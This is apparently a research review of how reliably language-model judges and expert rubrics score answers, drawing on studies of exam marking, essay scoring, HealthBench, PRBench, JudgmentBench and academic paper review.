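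In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. Under the rules, a right conclusion scores 0 to 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but the rules do not cover answers that omit the decisive section. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The exam's pass mark is roughly half marks, so the examiners' scores fell on opposite sides of it.

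Nearly all the models scored closer to the two lenient examiners than to the strict one. Across the three answers, 22 of the 26 models gave an average of at least 5, three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, at 2.3, came near the strict examiner. The 22 came from many developers and included both large and small models. On one answer, the three models that the researchers studied most closely considered the reasoning acceptable and gave it 5.5 or 6, while the lenient examiners considered it good and gave it 7 and 8. All of these scores are passes if the pass mark is half marks.

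Those three models agreed with each other far more than the examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 against 0.36. Without the three disputed answers, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. The models looked more reliable mainly because none of them took the strict view. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with most examiners will also get the lenient reading, even though nobody has decided that it is right.

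Three answers and one strict examiner are too few to show how models generally treat gaps in marking rules, but they illustrate a problem that anchors cannot solve, because the anchors' own scores would depend on which examiner marked them. Someone with the authority to decide how much a missing citation lowers the score has to do so and write it into the rules. Clinicians may have to make the same decision about an answer that tells the parent of a feverish baby to "contact a doctor" without saying how soon.

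In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, although the scale allowed half marks throughout. Any pass mark from 4 to 7 would produce the same verdicts, so a developer could not make this judge slightly stricter by raising the pass mark.

### When the judge model changes

A judge can lose its calibration when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. Four pairs were successive versions in one family and the fifth spanned two generations of Llama.

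| Change of judge | Change in average score | Weighted kappa with human scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32, 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36, 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38, 0.38 |

All five changes in average score were larger than chance would produce. Their direction was unpredictable, even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient at one update and much more severe at the next. All the judges ran on a single hosting platform, so changes in how the platform runs a model may have contributed.

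A developer who tracks a chatbot's average score each month could mistake a change of judge for a change in quality. On the essays, switching the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would lower the average score by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even though no essay had changed. Calibrating each version separately on 100 anchor essays reduced this false drop to 0.1 points on average, and to within about 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

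Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five pairs and might have changed in the fifth, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change only a judge's severity. A developer who checks agreement can therefore detect that a judge has changed, but not whether it has become harsher or more lenient, or by how much, and recalibrating requires knowing both.

A direct check is to have the old and new versions score the same anchor essays and compare their averages. With 20 essays, this would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays, so the number of essays should depend on the smallest change that would affect a decision. The human scores on the anchors can also go out of date if people's standards change, as they did when Arena's voters became harder to please within months.

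The comparison requires access to both versions, which a developer may not have. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the judges, became unavailable during the study after its provider restricted access. A developer who has already stored the old version's scores on the anchors can still make the comparison.

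## Expert-written criteria for each item: HealthBench and PRBench

The Thai examiners disagreed because their marking rules did not cover a missing citation. Experts can prevent some of these disputes by writing down, for each question, what a good answer says and which mistakes it avoids. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses this method for 5,000 conversations. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

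### From verdicts to a score

Each criterion describes something an answer might do and is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) quotes two of them. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections adds 7 points, and recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose subtracts 8. The grader, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns "met" or "not met". For a criterion with negative points, "met" means the answer contains the mistake.

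HealthBench adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets and divides by the total of the positive points. Autorubric does the same, but in HealthBench a single answer can score below 0. Suppose a physician writes four criteria for a question about a missed dose of warfarin, worth +10, +7, +5 and −8, the last for recommending a double dose. An answer that meets the first, third and fourth earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 of 22 possible points, or 32%. An answer that meets only the fourth scores −8/22, or −36%. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1.

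### Why criteria might support absolute claims

The case for using such criteria to say that answers are good enough has four steps.

1. An expert states beforehand what an answer to this question must contain or avoid.
2. Each verdict concerns one answer, so it does not depend on how good the other answers are.
3. An expert can judge the same answer on the same criterion, which gives researchers a verdict to check the grader against.
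4. Researchers can therefore count how often the grader passes an answer that the expert fails.

Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria to make an absolute claim about Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results. In September 2026 they entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews. On 413 questions about possible emergencies, 94.9% of the overviews referred the user to care with appropriate urgency. Comparing overviews with one another could not have produced that figure. Its accuracy depends on the criterion and the grader.

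### Whether the criteria are right

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark like HealthBench for law and finance, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. Experts who had not written a task reviewed its criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them.

But some expert criteria are wrong. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for first-aid advice that the answer should have given. In another case, the criteria both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria and nobody had reconciled them.

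Criteria that are correct in one country can also be wrong for a user in another. In one of the adapted conversations, about a person with chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not driving. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and a plain translation of its criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the version that Japanese physicians had approved. Of 54 answers, three from each of 18 models, none met the translated criterion on calling an ambulance, while 48 met the Japanese one.

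This barely showed on the leaderboard. Adapting the benchmark raised the average score by only 0.027 and left the ranking of the 18 models much the same (Kendall's tau of 0.82). But when the grader judged identical answers again, 17.7% of verdicts changed where the criterion's wording had changed, compared with 7.3% where it had not. To say how many answers are acceptable, a health developer needs criteria from clinicians who know the health system its users depend on.

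Experts can review a model's draft instead of writing every word themselves. In the Japanese study, GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, and specialists accepted its proposal for 81% of criteria and wrote only 4% afresh. The model was good at replacing drug names, institutions and phone numbers, while the physicians changed point values, split criteria that combined several requirements and removed bad ones.

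Criteria that a model writes without this supervision tend to be worse. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that replacing them with expert criteria made judges about 27% more accurate on the RubricBench benchmark. The model's criteria had focused on features such as format and length.

The specific facts that a criterion names may matter more than who wrote it. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one containing a false claim. The most specific rubrics separated the two best, and a model had written those rubrics using reference information about the correct answer. Removing the criteria that checked particular facts raised the share of hard pairs with tied scores from 3.6% to 39%. These results count against the view that expert authorship itself supports absolute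 claims. Someone still has to know which facts the answer needs, and the model here received them from its source material.

### How much severity a criterion leaves

A judge that scores essays from 0 to 1,000 can be 189 points too harsh and still rank them well. A criterion such as "tells the user to call 119" leaves less room for this kind of error, but one such as "responds with appropriate urgency" still requires the grader to set a threshold. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the requirements in HealthBench's shared criteria. By majority vote, 70% called for a value judgement rather than a check of fact or procedure.

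Graders seem to differ less in severity on HealthBench than on essays. *Health-SCORE* (2026) had GPT-4.1 and o3 grade the same GPT-5 answers on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and their average scores were never more than one percentage point apart. Sunkavalli's 12 essay judges were spread over 219 points out of 1,000. The comparison somewhat favors HealthBench, because *Health-SCORE* used only two graders, both made by OpenAI, and they may be lenient in the same way.

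The graders' agreement also depends on the kind of criterion. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave five judges from three companies a sample of HealthBench's shared criteria, which apply to many conversations, and found a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.38 between the judges. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, found kappas of 0.74 to 0.88 between models on HealthBench Professional, whose criteria are specific to each conversation. The two studies used different judges and answers, so this difference is weak evidence on its own. Farrow and colleagues tested this more directly. Their three graders differed considerably in how well they recognised false claims with a generic rubric, and the gap narrowed as the rubrics became more specific.

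Rewriting vague criteria does not always improve agreement. Han and Kim had a model clarify the criteria on which their judges disagreed most, but on HealthBench this brought the judges no closer to each other or to the physicians. The prompt around the criteria mattered more. The judges' macro F1 against physicians was 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading prompt, about 0.06 lower than with the study's own prompt.

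### Agreement with physicians

HealthBench tested its grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707, while the physicians' macro F1 against each other was 0.681. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does.

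Physicians do not agree with each other very well. Borgohain and Mariathas found that they split on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had exactly two physicians. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", 100 typical cases would break down roughly as follows:

| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 66 | 11 |
| First physician: not met | 11 | 12 |

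The physicians agree on 78 of the 100 cases, but Cohen's kappa is only about 0.38. When one physician marks a criterion "not met", the other agrees in 12 of 23 cases.

This weakens the last step of the argument. Researchers can count the cases that the grader passes and a physician fails, but in about half of them a second physician might have passed the answer too. Researchers could separate the grader's mistakes from ordinary disagreement between physicians by collecting several physicians' verdicts on each case and using a set procedure to resolve split verdicts.

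Newer judges have not clearly done better. Han and Kim's panel included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and its best macro F1 was 0.689. Han and Kim left out cases on which physicians were evenly split, which should make the task easier, but this also makes "not met" verdicts rarer and can lower macro F1. They also ran the judges with little or no reasoning before each verdict.

### Why physicians disagree

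Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of the variance in their verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of it to which physician gave the verdict and 15.8% to which criterion it concerned, leaving 81.8% unexplained. In Sunkavalli's essay scores, differences in strictness between model judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance. Physicians appear to differ much less in overall strictness than model judges do, although the tasks were different.

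The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, but not all of it is disagreement, because variance also arises when some answers meet a criterion and others do not. The split rate gives a rough estimate of each share. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance between two verdicts on the same case is half the probability that they differ, or about 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so disagreement about the same answer makes up nearly three-fifths of the total, and differences between answers make up a little under a quarter.

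Choosing physicians by specialty seems unlikely to reduce this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, though they had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had graded.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain. A developer can therefore reduce disagreement a little by including the patient's age, medications and symptoms in test questions. Most of the disagreement would remain, because these categories explained only about 3% of it.

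### How much of the borderline pattern is arithmetic

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree about borderline ones. They measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians' verdicts that were "met". Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94% and on 38.5% where it was below 50%.

Part of this pattern follows from the measure of quality, which is the share of "met" verdicts. When two physicians judge a case, that share is 50% if they disagree and 0% or 100% if they agree, so disagreement would peak in the middle even if they had tossed coins. Averaging over several cases weakens this effect but does not remove it, because an answer with nearly all its verdicts "met" can have few disagreements.

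To reduce the effect, the researchers left each case out when they calculated the quality of its answer. The pattern remained, but it explained much less of the disagreement, with pseudo R² falling from 8.3% to 3.0%. They warn that some of the arithmetic effect may remain. The evidence is also weaker for bad answers than for good ones, because the lowest group combined all answers below 50% and physicians often disagreed in that group.

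If the borderline effect is real, a single physician's verdict is least reliable on the very answers that decide a chatbot's pass rate.

### Criteria written for a single question

HealthBench's check covers only 34 criteria, which are shared across many conversations. Physicians wrote most of the other criteria for a single conversation each. Agnoli and colleagues applied 41,180 criteria to Google's overviews, and 35,028 of them (85%) were written for a single conversation. The 0.709 is not evidence about the grader's verdicts on those criteria.

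The overviews met 91% of the shared criteria on accuracy and completeness but only 43% of the criteria written for the specific question. A grader could do well on criteria that nearly every answer meets and still have trouble with the question-specific ones.

PRBench and the Japanese study provide evidence about criteria written for single questions.

| | Criteria checked | Experts with each other | Grader with experts |
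|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 34 shared criteria | macro F1 0.68 | macro F1 0.71 |
| PRBench | Criteria for 101 tasks | kappa 0.59, macro F1 0.81 | kappa 0.60, macro F1 0.80 |
| Japanese adaptation | Criteria for 77 conversations | kappa 0.51 | kappa 0.70 |

For PRBench, two experts and three candidate judges marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with them slightly less, with a kappa of 0.54. Akyürek and colleagues had asked the rubric writers for criteria that each test one thing and that most readers would judge the same way. That may be why PRBench's experts agreed more than HealthBench's physicians did, although law and finance could also be easier to mark than medicine.

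In the Japanese study, the physicians' score of 0.51 measures agreement between two physicians, while the grader's 0.70 measures its agreement with verdicts settled by a group that included physicians. A single physician would probably have scored above 0.51 against those verdicts too. The physicians had also been revising the criteria in the same sitting, so they may have understood the criteria better than an outside physician would.

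On individual answers, the scores from Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the nine graders, differed from the physicians' by an average of 0.14, on a scale where 1 is full marks. For GPT-6.1-Sol the average difference was 0.26. Even errors of 0.14 could put many answers on the wrong side of a pass mark.

Kappa and macro F1 also do not show how many of a grader's errors raise an answer's score. The score rises if the grader wrongly returns "met" on a criterion that rewards advising urgent care, or "not met" on one that penalizes recommending a double dose of warfarin. A developer can count both kinds of error from the same verdicts, and should make a separate count for the criteria on which a mistake could injure someone.

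### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. It contains 525 conversations in which clinicians ask the questions, and 1,135 criteria that physicians wrote and vetted. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports HealthBench Professional results on a scale from 0 to 100, adjusted for answer length. Without the adjustment, a model could raise its score by writing longer answers, which have more chances to mention something that earns points.

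Each conversation has only about two criteria, compared with a median of 11 in HealthBench, so one verdict can decide much of an answer's score. Many criteria also combine several requirements. Some award full points to an answer that does "at least one of the following", while others require all of them.

Dixit and Hosseini tested how much this matters by splitting the combined criteria and regrading the same answers. Suppose a criterion worth 8 points lists four pieces of advice and asks for at least one. An answer that gives one piece earns 8 points before the split and 2 after it, because each piece is then worth 2 points. If the criterion instead requires all four, an answer that gives three earns nothing before the split and 6 points after it.

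When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both answered and graded, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores, as expected, by 8.4 points out of 100 on the conversations that contained them. When GPT-5.4 graded the same answers, the drop was 15.9 points. Splitting the "all of the following" criteria raised scores, also as expected, by 18.9 points on the conversations that contained them.

Over the whole benchmark, the two effects partly cancelled out. Splitting every combined criterion lowered the scores of six models by 1.7 to 2.9 points with one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 points with another. As with severity, this design choice changed the scores but not the ranking of the models.

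The original scoring may still be right. If any one of four drugs would treat the patient, an answer that names one should get full points. Whether partial credit makes sense is a clinical question, and Dixit and Hosseini did not ask clinicians.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

A grader can judge every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous mistake. Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens. They had o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark. Other models, which did not see the criteria, then inserted a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. The researchers graded both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric.

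Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, reviewed 117 pairs from HealthBench. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

On all three benchmarks, the two versions most often got the same score. The researchers reported the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. A share of 0.5 would mean that neither version scored higher more often than the other. The share for HealthBench was 0.599, so the original scored higher in only about 20 percentage points more of the pairs than the altered version did. The share for HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably because its few criteria cover fewer facts.

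HealthBench's rubrics were more likely to cover mistakes that the physician could have foreseen. They often covered wrong treatments and failures to send a patient to hospital. They rarely covered wrong doses or wrong numerical cut-offs, although the reviewers agreed strongly that these could change a patient's care. An answer could give many different wrong doses, and physicians will not write a criterion for each one.

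Real models may make the foreseeable mistakes more often than they occurred in this experiment, and if so, rubrics would catch more mistakes. Nobody had verified the original answers, so they may have contained errors of their own. But a high rubric score shows only that an answer met the listed criteria, not that the answer is safe.

General criteria do not reliably catch errors. One of HealthBench's shared criteria requires an answer to contain no factual errors, and 93.4% of the Google overviews it applied to met it. Yet where physicians had named specific false or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made at least one of them. Among those that had passed the general check, 28% did. GPT-4.1 judged both kinds of criteria, so it evidently recognised many errors only when a criterion described them.

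Checking answers against outside sources can catch some errors that a rubric misses. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs with tied scores, divided each answer into claims and searched for evidence on every claim. This check flagged the inserted error in about 78% of pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real errors, but a developer who blocked every flagged answer would still lose many good ones.

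### Faults that merits outweigh

HealthBench adds up points, so an answer can make up for a serious fault with points earned on other criteria. Three answers to the question about a missed dose of warfarin illustrate this.

| | +10 | +7 | +5 | −8, recommends a double dose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | met | not met | met | met | 32% |
| Answer B | met | met | met | met | 64% |
| Answer C | met | not met | not met | not met | 45% |

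Answer B recommends the double dose but is otherwise complete. Answer C is brief and safe. B scores higher, and with a pass mark of 50% only B passes, even if every verdict behind the scores is correct.

The result also depends on the points, which are harder to verify than the verdicts. A second physician can check whether an answer recommends a double dose, but can't tell from the answer whether it should lose 8 points or 80 for that. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians stated no rationale for ranking one element above another, so different items may follow different standards. *GAPS* instead derives its criteria from clinical guidelines. PRBench's experts choose one of six levels of importance before they pick a number, which should make the points more consistent.

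### A score without a pass mark

HealthBench does not define a passing score. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, but 84.2% on the shared criteria alone. Neither figure is the share of overviews that a physician would accept. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for omitted content, and the overviews averaged only 283 words, so some may have been sound answers that were shorter than the physicians wanted. The researchers advise reading their scores as relative comparisons rather than as measures of absolute quality.

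The figures for single requirements are easier to interpret. A developer can act on the finding that 94.9% of overviews made an appropriate referral in possible emergencies, and the referral criterion is among the 34 that physicians checked. To judge whether an answer is acceptable, someone still has to decide which requirements are essential and how many of the others an answer may miss. *ClinConsensus* sets a minimum and gives no credit to answers that meet too few of their 30 criteria.

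PRBench comes close to such a rule but does not use it. Under its instructions, a criterion is worth 8 to 10 points if an answer that misses it "would fail to adequately address the prompt". Criteria worth 4 to 7 points improve an answer but are not required for it to be acceptable, and faults worth −8 to −10 make it invalid or harmful. Taken literally, these definitions amount to a rule that an answer passes if it meets every criterion worth 8 or more and has no fault worth −8 or lower. Under that rule, answer C passes and A and B fail.

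Akyürek and colleagues report weighted averages instead, so it remains untested whether experts would accept the answers that pass this rule and reject the others. A health developer could find out by testing the rule against clinicians' own labels.

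## Rubrics and preferences from the same experts: JudgmentBench

Experts who score answers against a rubric may not rank them in the same order as experts who choose the better answer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of judgement from one pool of lawyers on the same 30 legal tasks. The lawyers' preferences recovered the intended order of the answers far better than their rubric scores did, and took less than half the time. This counts against using expert rubrics to rank answers, but bears less directly on pass marks.

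### Three intended levels of quality

The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection built by the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to revise an indemnification clause to favour the client, and another is to outline a reply brief. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts reviewed it. Some criteria deduct points for invented or irrelevant material.

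JudgmentBench compares rubric scores and preferences as measures of quality, so it needed an independent way to tell which answers were better. Using either measure to define quality would have guaranteed that it won. Agreement between lawyers would not have been a reliable standard, because lawyers can agree on a superficial feature. Court results would not have been reliable either, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

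The researchers therefore created the differences through prompting. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each task under a prompt that set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate", and generated 50 versions for each task and level.

A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good answer to the intermediate one in 67. Other ways of varying quality gave agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers did not want the comparisons to be too easy. Some "excellent" answers are therefore probably worse than the "good" ones they were paired with, so no method could be expected to recover the intended order every time.

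The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the rest. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, so no lawyer used both on the same task. In total, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

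| | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order (Spearman) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate: share of pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The win rate counts tied rubric scores as half a success. The 95% interval for the difference between the methods is 0.49 to 1.02 on the first measure and 7 to 19 percentage points on the second.

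### Why the two measures differ so much

The gap looks very large in win rate but modest in rank correlation, although both use the same judgements. The win rate counts each judgement separately, whereas the rank correlation checks the order of the three levels after pooling all the judgements on a task. Preferences are pooled by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, and rubric scores by averaging.

Pooling preferences makes a weak signal much stronger. About 17 lawyers compared the answers for each task. If each lawyer independently has a 67% chance of choosing the higher-level answer, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The actual pooled preferences ranked good answers above intermediate ones in 93% of tasks, excellent above good in 83%, and excellent above intermediate in 97%.

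The scale of the rank correlation exaggerates the contrast further. With three levels and no ties, the correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −0.5 or −1 otherwise. If 25 tasks were ordered correctly and five had one such swap, the average would be close to 0.908.

Pooling did little to improve the rubrics' results. Average rubric scores put the same three pairs of levels in the intended order in 60%, 53% and 57% of tasks, none reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. If a rubric leaves out whatever separates the levels, adding scorers makes the average more precise but doesn't help it distinguish the levels.

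Pooling helps a developer compare two chatbots over hundreds of questions, but it doesn't help with a verdict on a single answer, for which the relevant figure is 66.9%. Two lawyers comparing the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55% of the time, though they generally saw different versions of the answers.

### Model graders show the same pattern

Yang and colleagues also gave the tasks to eight language models. All eight did better when comparing answers than when applying the rubric. The table shows win rates for five of them.

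| | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order more often than the lawyers did, but this doesn't make it a better judge of legal work. In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the higher-level answer was also longer, so a program that always chose the answer with more words would have recovered the intended order more often than any lawyer or model.

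### Why the rubrics failed to separate the levels

The researchers compared lawyers' scores for excellent and intermediate answers one criterion at a time. The two answers earned the same points in 75.4% of cases, because both met the criterion or both missed it. The excellent answer earned more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%.

Lawyers' totals covered most of the available range, so the scores had not simply bunched at the top. A more likely explanation is that the rubrics covered the six varied qualities unevenly. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five rubrics and matched 80% of them to one of these qualities, mostly completeness. An answer can list every relevant provision of a contract, and collect the points, without mentioning that two of them conflict. A lawyer reading two answers side by side may notice that only one points out the conflict.

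Comparing two answers may also be easier than scoring one. Preferences beat rubrics even among lawyers with little experience, who have less unwritten expertise for a rubric to miss. The advantage was smallest among those with at least 20 years of practice, whose win rates were 55.7% for preferences and 50.6% for rubrics. Yang and colleagues say their design cannot separate the two explanations, or rule out that better rubrics would have done well.

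*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, criticizes the study because nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, and because the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover. Yang and colleagues addressed the second criticism with 1,500 pairs of answers that were stronger on some qualities than on others. GPT-5.4's win rate on these pairs was 58% for preferences and 45% for rubrics, so the gap remained, but no lawyers judged these answers.

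Deductions explain much of GPT-5.4's poor result with rubrics. The points it awarded rose from 9.4 for intermediate to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent, but the points it deducted also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The totals were almost level at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 would have scored excellent above intermediate in 83% of tasks instead of 37%.

If those deductions were correct, the "excellent" answers did contain more faults, perhaps because longer answers leave more room for them. The rubric would then have been right to depart from the intended order, which ranked them higher. This cannot explain the lawyers' results, though, because removing their deductions raised the same figure only from 57% to 63%.

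### How much of the advantage was length

Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. To test how much length affected the judgments, JudgmentBench asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the lower-level answer replaced by a longer one. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the replacement would have about 3,000. The difference in length stayed the same, but the lower-level answer was now the longer one.

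The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Half the difference between the two rates gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval is about 44% to 94%.

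The split assumes that only length changed, but a model told to write 3,000 words may add useful analysis or padding, and either would change the quality of the answer. Not all of L is bias, either, because a longer memo may cover exceptions that a client needs to know about. Arena's adjustment for length has the same problem.

Under the model, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if both answers were equally long, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. Length could therefore explain most of the gap between the methods, although the two figures come from different sets of comparisons and length may have influenced the rubric scores too. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers gained no advantage when model judges graded them against a rubric. A developer who wants to pass short, safe answers would see that as an advantage of rubrics.

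### An order without an acceptable level

One strong model wrote all the answers, and even at the lowest level it was asked for intermediate work. Every answer may have been good enough to send to a client, or on the harder tasks none may have been. The lawyers did not have to say whether an answer met that standard, and their preferences would fit either case equally well, so the study does not validate preferences as a way of setting a threshold.

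JudgmentBench does not show that rubrics fail to measure whether work meets a threshold either. Suppose a memo is acceptable if it identifies three provisions correctly. If two memos both do, they should get equal scores, even if every lawyer prefers the one with the more perceptive analysis. A rubric that checks essentials should produce many ties among competent answers.

But the result is a concern for anyone who sets a pass mark on a rubric total, because a memo that lawyers would reject for poor judgement can pass if the rubric mostly rewards completeness. The total also depends on who scores the answer. On the 206 occasions when several lawyers scored the same answer, they agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.442. Testing a pass mark on these totals would require the lawyers' own verdicts on which answers are acceptable.

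### Ordering and placement in paper reviews

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, did test both comparisons and scores at a cut-off. They had GPT-4o-mini assess the titles and abstracts of submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. In one method, the model rated each submission from 1 to 10. In another, it chose the better of two submissions, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. A submission counted as acceptable if its human reviewers' average score was at least 6.

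On a sample of 232 papers, direct ratings and Elo ordered the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with the human scores were 0.422 and 0.410. At a pass mark of 6, however, direct rating failed only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo failed 66.4%. Direct rating passed nearly everything because the model had put 97% of its ratings between 6 and 8.

This looks like evidence that comparisons are better at finding a threshold. But Elo ratings have no natural place on a scale from 1 to 10, so the researchers had to put them there with the formula

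score = 1 + 9 × (rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

The worst paper always gets 1 and the best always gets 10, even if all the papers are terrible. Ratings spread between 1 and 10 will tend to fall on both sides of 6, whether or not the model can distinguish acceptable papers from unacceptable ones.

Huang and Zhou therefore gave each method its own pass mark, chosen so that about as many papers failed as under the human scores. They ran this check on the 8,655 submissions that authors had not withdrawn, 59.5% of which scored below 6.

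| | False pass rate | False fail rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating, pass mark of 6 | 99.5% | 0% | 0.004 |
| Elo, pass mark of 6 | 39% | 54% | 0.076 |
| Direct rating, matched pass mark | 33% | 56% | 0.112 |
| Elo, matched pass mark | 37% | 55% | 0.079 |

Once the pass marks matched the true rate, direct rating scored slightly higher than comparison, by 0.032 in kappa (interval 0.006 to 0.058), with about a quarter as many calls to the model. Comparison's earlier advantage came from spreading the scores around the pass mark, not from ordering the papers better.

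Extra ratings do not have this effect. On the smaller sample, averaging five direct ratings per paper raised the rank correlation from 0.396 to 0.482, but kappa at the original pass mark stayed at 0.046.

Setting the matched pass mark requires knowing the true failure rate, which a developer usually wants the judge to estimate. Neither method was good enough to use, because rejecting every paper would have been right 59.5% of the time, more often than either method at either pass mark. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and saw only abstracts, so a current model reading whole papers might do much better.

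### What sways a comparison

Comparing answers draws attention to small differences, including ones that should not matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models from the Llama and Qwen families judge pairs of MT-Bench answers. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons. When they scored the answers separately, the order of the scores flipped in only 9% of cases.

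A second test used prompts with formatting rules that a program could check. When both answers followed all the rules, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called them a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

Steady scores could mean that the judges were not distinguishing better answers from worse ones. To test this, the researchers paired an answer that followed every rule with one that broke one to three of them. Direct comparisons and separate scores both usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer also sounded assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while separate scores remained about as accurate as before.

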